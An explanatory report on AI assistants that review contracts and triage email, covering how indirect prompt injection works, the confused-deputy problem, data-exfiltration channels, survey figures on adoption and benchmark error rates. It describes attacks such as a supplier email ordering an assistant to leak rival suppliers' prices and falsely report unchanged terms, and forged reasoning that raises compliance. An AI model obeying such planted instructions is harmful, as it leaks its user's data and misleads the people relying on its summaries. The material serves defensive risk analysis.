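# AI assistants for contract review and email triage: business use and security exposure

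## How an AI assistant reads text from outsiders

AI assistants for office work read, summarise or draft text for a user. They are built on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, PowerPoint and other Microsoft programs, and contract review software that compares a supplier's draft with a company's preferred terms. Some assistants can also send mail, move files or update records. An assistant that can act in this way is usually called an agent, and each function it can call (search, forward, pay) is called a tool.

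Companies buy these assistants largely to handle text that other people wrote, such as supplier contracts, client briefs and incoming email. This creates a security problem, because whoever writes a text can include words meant for the assistant, and those words can change what it reports, discloses or does. This is possible because of how language models process text.

### What the model receives

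A language model repeatedly computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, given the tokens so far. It has no direct access to a mailbox or filing system. Its answer depends only on what it learned in training and the tokens that the surrounding software passes to it at that moment.

The text an office assistant reads usually opens with the developer's instructions, called the system prompt, which set out what the product is for and what it must refuse. The user seldom sees them. The user's request comes next. The rest is the email or contract the user attached, plus any passages the software found by searching the company's mail and files, a step called retrieval. According to Microsoft, when a user types a request in Word, Copilot looks up related emails, chats and documents, and the request goes to the model together with what the search found, as a "grounded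 prompt". Microsoft also counts files, images and links that the user attaches as grounding.

Developers label the parts of the text a model receives. In OpenAI's *harmony response format*, special tokens mark where each message starts and ends, and a header gives the message's role, such as user or tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Tool output and quoted text have "No Authority", so the model should treat a command inside a retrieved email as information unless it has a higher-ranking instruction to act on the command. But unquoted plain text in a user's message carries the user's authority. On a literal reading, a supplier's email that a user pastes in without marking it as a quotation therefore has the same authority as the user's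 own words.

The labels are themselves tokens in the same stream, and nothing forces the model to follow them. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes this to the models' design, in which all tokens pass through the same attention mechanism. That mechanism relates each token to the others and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Models learn to follow the labels from examples in training. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not a hard security boundary. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's released models do not fully match the rules, including that training cannot cover every situation and that a model can give the right outputs in training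 for reasons that do not carry over to new cases.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the programmer's command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can't run that text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models allow no such fix. David C writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", so developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

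Commands are hard to strip out before the model sees them, because whether a sentence is a command depends on its context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes an email that is plain data when the user asks for a summary but in another context implies a directive to share project details, which the system prompt forbids. Vocabulary does not reliably identify commands either. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) finds that 61.5% to 82.3% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also occur in a set of 50,000 user messages, depending on how the software splits text into tokens. Those messages came from ordinary chat. Contracts are probably harder still because, as Heimann, Taylor and Jacob point out in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026), they are full of legitimate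 commands, some now addressed to AI reviewers.

Models keep some track of who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different role labels and trained a classifier to recover the label from the model's internal state. Because only the labels differed, the classifier could learn nothing else. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. For passages in the style of the model's private reasoning, the classifier assigned an average probability of 85% to that role, both before and after the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as the user's text, so style had outweighed the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

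A model does not necessarily obey every command it reads. In another test by the same researchers, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a plain injected command to upload a secret file. The test used models that OpenAI released in 2025, and all but one complied in at most 2% of runs. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, compliance rose to between 56% and 70%. The phrasing would have made no difference if an enforced boundary had separated instructions from data. LLMON is an attempt to come closer to such a boundary. It wraps every instruction and every piece of data in its own typed, numbered block and trains the model to carry out only the instructions that a separate call names, though the model still has to learn this rule from training data.

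### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined "prompt injection", after SQL injection, to describe the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in the same input. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts them in content that someone else's assistant will read, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. The instructions may be invisible to a human reader and need not look like commands.

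Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, in which a person tricks a model into producing something its maker forbids. The distinction matters because a company that thinks prompt injection means embarrassing chatbot answers will conclude that the problem is the model vendor's to fix and ignore it.

Indirect prompt injection entered the research literature in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that someone other than the user could attack a model. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. The team demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. An attacker could plant text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to a target whose assistant processed incoming mail. They argued that letting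 a model process untrusted text is much like letting a computer run a stranger's code.

Their list of harms included data theft, fraud, self-spreading emails and "Manipulated Content", meaning wrong summaries of documents or emails. They expected this last risk to be greater when the user would find the answer hard to check, as with a long document or one in a foreign language. The demonstrations were qualitative and the systems are long out of date, but the list is less dated. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) still uses an email assistant as its standard case, in which a user asks for a summary of the day's unread mail and a draft reply to each message, and one message contains an order to forward the user's passport number.

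### The confused deputy

Text from an outsider matters more because the assistant that reads it usually has the user's access. Security engineers call this arrangement the confused deputy, after a story in Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user told the compiler to write some optional output to a file with that name, and the compiler overwrote the billing records, which the user had no permission to change. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority apart. He proposed tying each permission to the specific file and purpose it was granted for.

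Microsoft says Copilot can access only what the signed-in user is allowed to see. This stops employees from using Copilot to read colleagues' restricted files, but it does little against an outsider whose email contains instructions that Copilot follows. If Copilot follows them while the finance director is using it, every permission check passes because the session has the finance director's access.

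David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a successful attack can achieve. David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling a party's information should drop to that party's privileges. An assistant reading a supplier's email could then do only what the company would let the supplier do. The rule is appealingly simple, but an assistant that cannot open last year's contract while it reads the renewal request is much less useful.

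He and colleagues also describe a limit to restricting the assistant's tools. Removing tools that a task doesn't need stops attacks that depend on them, such as one that makes a payment when the user asked for a summary, but it doesn't stop attacks that only change a call the task requires. If the assistant's job is to send a reply, for example, an attacker can try to change what the reply says.

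### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the three conditions an attacker needs to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison (2025) noted in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the same combination lay behind EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A mailbox meets the first two conditions, since it holds private correspondence and anyone can write to it. An assistant can send data out without using email, by loading an image from a web address or showing a link for the user to click, with the stolen text included in the address.

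In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's guidance for companies, Bush and Gray advise removing at least one condition. They think this greatly reduces or eliminates the worst outcome, even if the injection succeeds. They are right about data theft, but their advice covers less than it seems to.

In an invented case, a purchasing manager at a furniture maker receives an email from the company's packaging supplier asking to renew the supply contract for a year. The attached terms raise the price by 9% and lengthen the notice period from one month to six. The email also contains instructions for the manager's AI assistant to look up what the company pays other packaging suppliers, include the figures in its reply, and tell the manager that the terms have not changed. The assistant can search the manager's files and send email.

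| What the company takes away | Can the email still cause a leak of other suppliers' prices? | Can it still cause other unwanted actions? | Can it still cause a false summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, such as a reply that accepts the renewal | Yes |
| Private data: the assistant sees only this email and its attachment | No | Yes, the same reply | Yes |
| The way out: the assistant cannot send mail, load web images or show links | Only if the manager sends a draft that contains the figures | Yes, inside the company, if the assistant can edit records | Yes |
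| Untrusted content: the assistant does not read outside mail | No | No | No, but there is no summary either |

Only the option in the last row protects the manager from being misled, but it also prevents the assistant from doing the task. It would also have to cover old mail, since a search can bring up a supplier's message from months ago.

An attack through a false summary needs neither private data nor an outgoing channel, because the manager completes it by signing. Defences that monitor an agent's actions do not help here. AttriGuard, for instance, tests whether the agent would still propose a tool call if outside text had less influence, and He and colleagues expressly exclude attacks that work only through the assistant's written answer. Contract review is exposed to this kind of attack because the assistant must read the counterparty's draft to review it. In the systems Heimann and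 colleagues study, which answer questions such as whether a contract contains a service-level agreement, the untrusted text is the task input.

He and colleagues also exclude open delegation. If the manager tells the assistant to do whatever the supplier's email asks, the supplier has no need to inject anything.

### Who the attacker might be

An outside attacker normally controls only the text they supply. In He and colleagues' analysis, the realistic attacker cannot alter the user's request, the system prompt or the model, does not know the exact task, and never sees the assistant's output, so they have to write text that works across many systems. He and colleagues also test against an attacker who knows the task and the defences and can watch each attempt fail, though they consider such an attacker unlikely in practice.

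A fraudster writing from outside the company is a realistic attacker. The fraudster chooses the wording, attachments and displayed sender name, and can send the same message to thousands of companies, but has to get past the spam filter. The aim may be to steal data or to obtain a payment, as in business email compromise, where the attacker poses as an executive or a supplier.

A counterparty, the other side of a contract, falls between the two descriptions. It writes the whole draft, often over several rounds, and knows that the customer will check the liability and termination clauses, even if it has never seen the playbook, the customer's list of positions to check against. It may be able to buy the same review product and rehearse, and it can then see from the customer's mark-up which clauses the review caught. But a counterparty also signs its name to the document and has a business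 relationship to lose. Bush and Gray note that a competitor or an opposing party, unlike a lawyer, is not bound by professional conduct rules, though it could face civil claims. It is unknown how often counterparties attempt attacks. Heimann and colleagues found few documented cases and planted their own attacks for testing.

A fraudster who takes over a supplier's mailbox gains much of the supplier's credibility. Messages come from the supplier's real address, so they pass checks on the sender. The fraudster can also read earlier correspondence, learn the contract number and the usual invoice amount, and reply in an existing thread, where both the manager and the assistant have reason to treat the message as routine. A rule that lets the assistant act more freely on mail from known suppliers would help this kind of fraudster most.

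## How many organisations use AI on contracts and email

Planted instructions only work if an AI assistant reads them, so a company's exposure depends partly on how common these assistants are. Published figures for AI use by in-house legal teams (the lawyers a company employs itself) range from 16% to 96%, mostly because the surveys asked about different things. About nine in ten teams now use AI for something, but at the end of 2025 only about three in ten used it to review contracts. For email, the best figures are Microsoft's Copilot sales, which had reached about 7% of its business subscribers by July 2026. There seems to be no published count of assistants that can send email without a person's approval.

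### Contract review

LegalOn, which sells contract review software, has the most useful survey series because it asks about contract review specifically. LegalTechTalk's *AI Adoption in Legal Contract Review Grows 75% Year-over-Year* reports that 14% of legal teams used AI for contract review in the 2025 survey of 286 legal professionals, up from 8% in early 2024. LegalOn surveyed 452 in-house legal professionals in December 2025. Policarpio's *AI Adoption in Contract Review Doubles Year-Over-Year* (2026) reports that the share of teams actively using AI for contract review had doubled in a year and nearly quadrupled since 2024. The announcement doesn't give the share, but twice 14% is 28% and four times 8% is 32%, so it was probably just under 30%.

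The announcement gives more prominence to a larger figure, the 52% of teams that were "using or evaluating" AI for contract review. By the same arithmetic, nearly half of those teams were only evaluating it, though they may well have tested it on real supplier drafts.

LegalOn ran both surveys with In-House Connect, a free, sponsor-supported training and networking platform for company lawyers. Its users may be keener on new software than other lawyers, so the true level of AI use could be lower. The growth is easier to believe, since the same bias probably affected both surveys.

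The workload explains much of the demand. In the 2025 survey, 52% of organisations handled between 101 and 1,000 contracts a year, and most spent two to four hours on each. LegalOn calculates that a team with 500 contracts spends about 188 working days a year reviewing them. Among large organisations, 18% used AI for contract review, compared with 12% of smaller teams. Most teams in the December survey had some kind of clause library or playbook, but Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Contract AI Use Accelerating* notes that only a small minority had a fully comprehensive one.

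### Any use of AI in legal work

The figures for any use of AI by lawyers are about three times as high. *State of AI in Legal* (2026), from Ironclad, another seller of contract software, reports that 92% of legal professionals use AI for legal work, based on a survey of 822 people in law firms and in-house teams. Ironclad's earlier figures were 74% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. Other surveys found rapid growth, so the fall in 2025 probably came from a change in the mix of respondents.

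LegalOn's *2026 In-House Legal Pulse* (2026) also reports a figure of 92%, this time for in-house teams using AI for any purpose. LegalOn also sponsored the contract review series, so its commercial interest cannot explain the gap between 92% and just under 30%. Growth between the two surveys cannot explain much of the gap either. Even if use for contract review had kept doubling every year, it would have reached only about 45% by August 2026, when the later results came out.

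Most of that 92% is light use. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse Embraces AI…And Does Little With It* (2026) reports LegalOn's finding that 54.9% of respondents were still experimenting, without shared workflows or standards, while 26.5% had standardised their prompts and workflows. Another 8.8% had connected AI to their own playbooks and policies. Only two respondents (2.0%) had AI support from the arrival of a request through the period after signature. These percentages fit a sample of 102 people, so the larger ones could easily be off by eight to ten points.

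The Association of Corporate Counsel (ACC), a professional body for in-house lawyers, published its methods in more detail. ACC and Everlaw, which sells software for searching documents in litigation, asked ACC members in June and July 2025 whether they were "currently using or planning to use generative AI" in their legal work. Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments* reports that 53% of the 657 respondents were already using it and another 14% were using test versions. Among American respondents, the share already using it rose from 23% in 2024 to 52% in 2025. ACC has more than 48,000 members, so if it invited all of them, about 1.4% took part, and members interested in AI were probably more likely to respond.

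Some of the smaller findings in that report rest on weak evidence. For example, it attributes the growth to companies lifting bans on AI, because the share of people citing a ban fell from 29% to 9%. Those answers came only from respondents who neither used AI nor planned to, who made up 2% of the Americans surveyed. The percentages fit a group of 11, in which 9% would be one person.

Another widely quoted figure probably comes from a sample almost as small. FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026) reports that 87% of general counsel (companies' chief lawyers) say their teams use generative AI, up from 44% a year earlier. FTI, a consultancy, produced the research with Relativity, which sells legal data software. Their researchers interviewed 30 chief lawyers in September 2025 and separately surveyed 224. It is unclear from the announcement which group the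 87% describes. It is probably the 30, since 26 out of 30 is 87% and the figures for individual tasks also fit a group of that size. The earlier figure also fits the number of interviews, since Relativity's *The General Counsel Report 2025* (2025) drew on 34, and 15 out of 34 is 44%. Even if the 30 had been a random sample, the true share could be from about 70% to 95%.

Their answers about tasks are still useful, because contract assistants summarise documents and find clauses. FTI reports that 83% were using or experimenting with AI for summaries, 63% for identifying contract clauses and 37% for first-pass review. However, only 20% were extremely comfortable using AI for contract analysis or review, according to The Global Legal Post's *Number of legal departments using Gen AI almost doubles in a year* (2026).

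How often lawyers use AI is a better guide than whether they use it at all. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) covers 506 American lawyers surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026, 111 of them in-house. Some 56% of the in-house lawyers used AI at least three times a week. The share among lawyers at firms was 47%, up from 27% a year earlier.

### Systems that companies have deployed

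The lowest figure comes from a report by World Commerce & Contracting (WorldCC), an association for people who manage commercial contracts, and Sirion, which sells contract management software. Artificial Lawyer's *Inhouse AI?* (2026) relates that only 16% of respondents listed AI or machine learning among the software tools their organisations had deployed, and 13% had digital playbooks or tools to help with them. A third of the organisations lacked even a store for signed contracts. A lawyer who pastes a draft into ChatGPT would probably not count that as a deployed contract tool.

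Artificial Lawyer presents these as results for in-house teams, but Sirion (2026) says the 170 respondents included legal, procurement and IT leaders. This makes the survey less comparable with the others, though it arguably better represents the people who review contracts. A survey of lawyers would leave out the purchasing manager at the furniture maker, who reads a supplier's renewal terms without a lawyer.

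Other measures of established use are also low. A 2026 survey for Axiom, which supplies lawyers on demand, found that 96% of in-house legal teams had adopted AI in some capacity but only 31% had begun using it widely, according to the Global Legal Post's *Majority of in-house legal teams still stuck in pilot phase*. In the ACC survey, 35% of those already using AI named contract management and compliance tracking among the areas that had benefited most. That is just under a fifth of all respondents, but others may use AI in these areas without seeing a benefit.

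The tools are often general-purpose. beSpacific's *66% of Inhouse Lawyers Using 'Raw' Chatbots* quotes an earlier Axiom survey of more than 600 senior in-house lawyers in eight countries. It found that 66% used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, while between 7% and 17% used AI tools made for legal work. WorldCC and Icertis, another contract software company, found a similar pattern. City AM's *New Study from Icertis and World Commerce & Contracting Dispels AI Disillusionment* reports that 47% of respondents said they used AI tools daily, but only one in four used AI through their contract management software.

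| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalOn on contract review (Policarpio) | 452 in-house legal professionals, December 2025 | Team actively uses AI in contract review | Just under 30%, by calculation |
| ACC and Everlaw | 657 ACC members, June–July 2025 | Already uses generative AI in legal practice | 53% |
| FTI Consulting and Relativity | Probably 30 chief lawyers, September 2025 | Team uses generative AI | 87% |
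| LegalOn on all uses | About 102 respondents, published August 2026 | Team uses AI | 92% |
| Ironclad | 822 people in law firms and in-house teams, published 2026 | Uses AI for legal work | 92% |
| Axiom (The Global Legal Post) | In-house teams, published 2026 | Has adopted AI in some capacity | 96% |
| WorldCC and Sirion | 170 people in legal, procurement, IT and other roles, February–April 2026 | Lists AI or machine learning among deployed tools | 16% |

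Nearly all the sponsors sell software or services to legal departments, and a high figure helps them persuade hesitant buyers that everyone else has already bought. But Sirion also sells AI, and the low figure suits its argument that companies must first put their contract data in order. These commercial interests are a reason to be cautious about every number in the table, but they don't show whether each one is too high or too low.

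The broad figures better estimate exposure to misleading summaries, because a general chatbot can produce these as easily as a contract tool can. However, they include many people who use AI only for research or for polishing their own prose. The lower figures for deployed systems are a better estimate of exposure to data theft.

### Client briefs and outside lawyers

Law firms and their clients may also put documents they receive from each other through an AI assistant. In the Law360 survey, 70% of lawyers at firms used AI at least once a week, and summarising documents was among the four most common uses in the profession. The survey did not establish how many of the summarised documents came from clients.

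Clients often don't know that their lawyers use AI. Clio, a legal software company, surveyed more than 500 legal professionals and 500 members of the public in the UK and Ireland for a 2026 report. The Law Gazette reports that 89% of the professionals used AI in some capacity, while only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer saying that AI was involved in their matter. The survey didn't match lawyers with their own clients. Some clients may also have forgotten a line in an engagement letter, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

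In the ACC survey, 59% of companies with their own lawyers did not know whether their outside law firms used generative AI on their matters, and 80% neither required nor encouraged them to use it. A company that does not use AI on its contracts may therefore still rely on advice from a law firm that used an AI assistant to read the counterparty's draft.

Some surveys have even less data on contracts or client briefs. *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (Basu, 2026) covers a poll by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright of more than 400 American general counsel and in-house litigation staff. In September 2025, 64% used customised generative AI, but the poll was about litigation.

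### Email and office documents

LegalOn's question has no equivalent for email, so the closest substitute is the number of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats. Microsoft first published that number in January 2026, when it had 15 million seats among 450 million business subscribers. The count excludes consumer subscriptions and business subscribers who use Copilot Chat, as Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. By July the total had passed 30 million, according to Microsoft (2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that this was up from 20 million a quarter earlier and equal to roughly 7% of business customers, and that many buyers were getting discounts of 20% to 40%.

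Companies vary widely around this average. Microsoft says that the bank HSBC has committed to 200,000 Copilot seats and that the accounting firm KPMG is extending Copilot across a workforce of more than 276,000. A fraudster who emails someone at a company like these has a good chance of reaching a Copilot user, but a much lower chance at most small suppliers.

Many people with a paid Copilot seat seem to have used it little. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* describes an internal memo, first reported in early July, in which Microsoft's Copilot chief said that only 20% to 30% of paying users used it in a given week. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* gives the same range but attributes it to surveys of companies. Of the 20 million seats known at the time, that would be four to six million people a week, or about 1% of Microsoft's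 business subscribers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave investors a very different impression at the end of July, saying that average weekly engagement with Copilot was "on par with Outlook and Teams". Both statements could be true if his average covered only people who open Copilot, but he did not define it.

Use has also grown since. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft said in October that daily users were up nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but Microsoft gave no new user total. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reports 470 million paid Microsoft 365 business seats.

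*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than a billion people a month use the Gemini app, Google's stand-alone chatbot. That total does not show how many companies use Gemini to read mail in Gmail or files in the rest of Google Workspace, its office suite.

None of these totals separates email from other work. Someone may pay for Copilot and use it only to make slides, though its searches may still bring in an outsider's email. In the Law360 survey, correspondence was one of the four main uses among lawyers. One consultant quoted there described much current use as "surface level", such as refining the language of emails. Refining one's own message brings in little outside text, but drafting a reply usually means giving the model the message being answered.

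### Time saved

Nadella also cited a trial in England's National Health Service (NHS), in which Copilot saved employees an average of 43 minutes a day, close to a tenth of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. The NHS is now rolling Copilot out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. Nadella did not say how the trial measured the saving or how much of it came from email. The method matters because staff who estimate their own savings may forget the time they spend checking and correcting drafts, and without a comparison group it is hard to know what they would have done without Copilot.

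LegalOn says teams save about six weeks of contract review time a year, and 79% of respondents to its December 2025 survey reported spending less time on routine legal tasks. Yet 88% of Ironclad's respondents said their teams' workloads had increased. Lawyers may be doing each task faster but taking on more tasks. If so, they may not be using the time they save to read contracts more carefully, which is how they would catch a false summary.

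### Assistants that can act

The number of assistants that may send or forward mail without a person approving each message matters most for data theft and unwanted replies, but it is the least documented. Microsoft said in July that companies had registered nearly 40 million agents in Agent 365, its system for managing them, within two months of its launch. That is more than the number of paid Copilot seats. But the total counts an agent that answers staff questions about holiday rules the same as one that writes to suppliers, and Nadella did not say how many of the agents were in regular use or what they were allowed to do.

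AI assistants are becoming more able to act. In June 2026 Microsoft released Cowork to all customers. Cowork carries out multi-step tasks using a customer's work data. Microsoft has also opened more than 650,000 actions in its business software to agents, including in finance and supply chain, under the same permissions as any other user. In October it said that automated tasks in Copilot had nearly doubled since July, again without giving a total.

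Surveys of lawyers measure interest more than use. According to LegalOn's announcement, 80% of survey respondents "have adopted, evaluated, or are learning about AI agents", which could include people who have never used one. In the same survey, 78% were comfortable with an agent doing the first review of a contract under a lawyer's supervision. The announcement gives no figure for agents working unsupervised.

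## The route from a supplier's document or email to a decision

A supplier's contract or email usually passes through several programs, and often several people, before a company acts on it. Most of them work from a shorter version than the previous program or person did, and rely on it to include everything important.

### Contract review

Contract review starts when a supplier sends a draft, usually as a Word file or a PDF, and someone in the legal or purchasing team loads it into the review software. Ironclad supports both formats. A component called an extractor then turns the file into text for the model. The software could instead show the model a picture of each page, but *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) found that this costs roughly a hundred times as much for Office documents. Most products therefore rely on extracted text, which can differ from what a person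 sees on the page.

The software may then divide the text into passages. Ironclad's *Contract Review Agent with Playbooks Is Now Generally Available* describes a chain of specialised components that turn the company's playbook into explicit rules, split the contract clause by clause, classify each clause and write edits. Simpler systems give the model the whole contract at once. Splitting lets the software prompt the model with a narrow question about a short passage. But if the software selects the wrong passages, the model never receives the relevant clause.

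The playbook questions come next. In Ironclad's standard playbooks, each "play" covers one clause. The software first searches for the exact wording of the company's preferred and fallback positions. If that fails, an AI model looks for any clause of the same type, but only if the administrator has chosen a clause type. Otherwise, the software reports that it did not detect the clause. It would then give the same message whether the supplier had reworded the liability cap or left it out.

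The software then proposes edits. Ironclad says its newer Contract Review Agent completes a first pass in under five minutes. In the company's example, the agent finds a liability cap of $1,000, proposes a cap tied to the fees paid, explains why, and offers a $2 million cap as a fallback. The lawyer can choose either position or make no change. Microsoft's *Copilot for Legal* describes similar functions in Word and Cowork, with edits shown as tracked changes and citations that link to the contract's wording. The software can also draw on the user's emails, documents and web searches during a review, and start tasks such as writing an email. Microsoft's *Legal Agent* documentation describes an earlier version that let users apply suggestions one by one or across the whole document.

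Several people may share the sign-off. Ironclad can send an unusual payment term to the finance team, whose approval covers only that clause. The approval stands as long as the clause's text doesn't change, presumably even if a later draft changes a definition the clause depends on. Ironclad also stores the clauses it detects so that the company can assess its risks later. A clause the software missed during review could be missing from those assessments too.

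Microsoft warns that Copilot may miss relevant clauses in long documents and says a qualified legal professional must review every output before anyone relies on it. Ironclad tells customers they no longer need to search a 40-page document for a clause. A lawyer who reads only the clauses the software flags will save time but will not find the ones it missed, and searching the document for those would use up some of that time.

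### A missed service-level commitment

Suppose the furniture maker is buying an online ordering system under a 40-page services agreement. In a schedule on page 34, the supplier promises that the system will be available 99.5% of the time each month. If it misses that target, the supplier owes a credit of 10% of the monthly fee, provided the customer claims it within 15 days.

The company's playbook includes a check for service-level commitments in the contract. Heimann and colleagues quote a real review question of this kind. The correct answer is "true" if the supplier has made explicit, measurable commitments, such as uptime guarantees, and "false" if it has made none or only general promises of service. Here the model wrongly answers "false", which the software displays as "none".

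| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The supplier's 40-page file | A copy in the review software | The extractor |
| Text extraction | The file | Plain text | The software that splits it |
| Splitting | The plain text | Passages selected for each question | The model |
| Playbook question | The question and the selected passages | "Service-level commitments: none" | The lawyer |
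| Proposed edits | The answer and the playbook | No edit, because the playbook treats these commitments as optional | The lawyer |
| Sign-off | A one-page summary with the answer "none" | Approval to sign | The purchasing manager |

The mistake could have happened at several of these steps, and the manager would see "none" in each case. The schedule might be a scanned image that the extractor skipped, or the search might have selected the section headed "Services" and missed the one headed "Availability". The model might have read the schedule and mistaken it for a general promise. The supplier might also have planted wording to make the model answer "none".

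The answer "none" is also hard to check, because there is no passage to link to and the reader has to search the contract again. A reader can catch a false "yes" in seconds if it comes with a link to the clause. The purchasing manager has no obvious reason to search the contract and never opens the file. Four months later the system is down for two days, and the company misses the deadline for claiming its credit.

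The error might have come to light if the playbook had required service-level commitments. The lawyer would then have asked the supplier to add some, and the supplier could have pointed to page 34. Li, who studies files that look different to a model and to a person, thinks the risk is greatest when the person who inspects a file is not the one who acts on the model's output. The furniture maker divides the work this way, which is a weakness even when the supplier is honest.

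### Accuracy without an attacker

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for how often models miss clauses in ordinary contracts. It tested 19 models, four of them proprietary, on the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (CUAD), a public collection of real commercial contracts. Specially trained law students had marked 41 types of clause in the contracts under lawyers' supervision. The test set contained 102 contracts and 4,128 questions. For each question, the model received the full contract and had to quote the relevant sentences or answer "no related clause", which was the correct answer to about 70% of the questions.

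The false "no related clause" rate measures the error in the furniture maker's case. It was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for two versions of GPT-4.1, but reached 30.6% for a compressed version of the open model Qwen3 8B. Liu and colleagues define the rate as a share of "test cases", but it must be a share of the questions that had a clause to find. Only about 30% of all questions had one, so a rate of 30.6% across all questions would mean that Qwen found no clauses, and its other scores show that it found some.

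A model can have a low rate of false "no related clause" answers and still be poor at review. The small open model Gemma 3 4B never gave one, but scored only 0.188 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented clauses. The best score was 0.644, for GPT-4.1 mini. The scoring was strict, since a quotation counted only if it covered the whole marked passage. Even so, GPT-4.1 mini's scores varied widely by clause type, from around 0.9 on the governing law and the names of the parties to close to zero on uncapped liability and the notice needed to stop a renewal. That notice period is one of the terms the furniture maker's packaging supplier changed in its renewal offer.

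Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) ran four models three times on all 510 CUAD contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the clauses that were present and wrongly reported 11.8% of the absent ones as present. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% and wrongly reported 19.1%, while the open model Llama 3.3 70B missed 18.0% and wrongly reported 7.7%. The models therefore differ partly in how readily they report a clause as present. GPT-5.2's miss rate is higher than GPT-4.1's in the earlier test, but the prompts and the number of contracts differed, so this is weak evidence that the newer model is worse.

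The purchasing manager needs to know how often "none" is wrong, which also depends on how common the clause is. If 60 of 100 contracts contained service-level commitments, a tool with GPT-5.2's average error rates would wrongly report "none" for about 7 of them and correctly report it for about 35 of the other 40. About one "none" in six would be wrong. If only 20 of the contracts contained such commitments, about one "none" in thirty would be wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because service levels are not among CUAD's 41 clause types.

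Yadav and Gurugubelli also found that about half of the clauses the models did detect had wrong content. The rate was 65% to 74% for amounts and obligations and 29% to 35% for dates. These figures probably overstate the problem, because a single AI model judged the answers under strict rules and most of the errors it found concerned the scope of a clause. Such errors could still matter, for example if an answer gives the liability cap but omits its exceptions.

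*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models on 24 contracts that lawyers had annotated. GPT-5.4 found 90% of the labelled items, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each found 86%. Some of the failures may have been differences in wording, since a few fields required an exact match. The sample is small, and the researchers work for Onit, whose own model had the best overall score. Still, the models had each whole contract, so a search that selected the wrong passages cannot explain the 10% to 14% of items they missed.

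A small model can have the opposite problem. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested Gemma-4 E4B on ContractNLI, in which a model must decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it. The model answered "not mentioned" for only about 5% of the statements that the agreements addressed, but it reported support or a contradiction for 43% of those that they did not address.

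Whether a missed problem or a false alarm is worse depends on who uses the result. *Thomson* (2026) uses the share of problems found as its main measure in a test of lawyers' final drafting checks, on the grounds that people can easily dismiss a false alarm but can't easily correct for a missed problem. That is true for a lawyer with the contract open, but a manager who receives only the summary may have no way to dismiss a false alarm either.

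Finding a clause is easier than deciding whether it is acceptable. In *PolicyGuard*, Malik, Singh and Azad (2026) checked five non-disclosure agreements against 95 rules from a real company playbook, and the company's legal team verified the 475 answers. With ordinary prompting, GPT-4.1 was right 75.8% of the time, and many of its errors were false alarms. Marking every clause acceptable would have scored 86.5% according to the paper's results, although its text puts the compliant share at about 70%. Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, using the Opus 4.6 model, scored 85.0% on a smaller set of 40 rules and four agreements.

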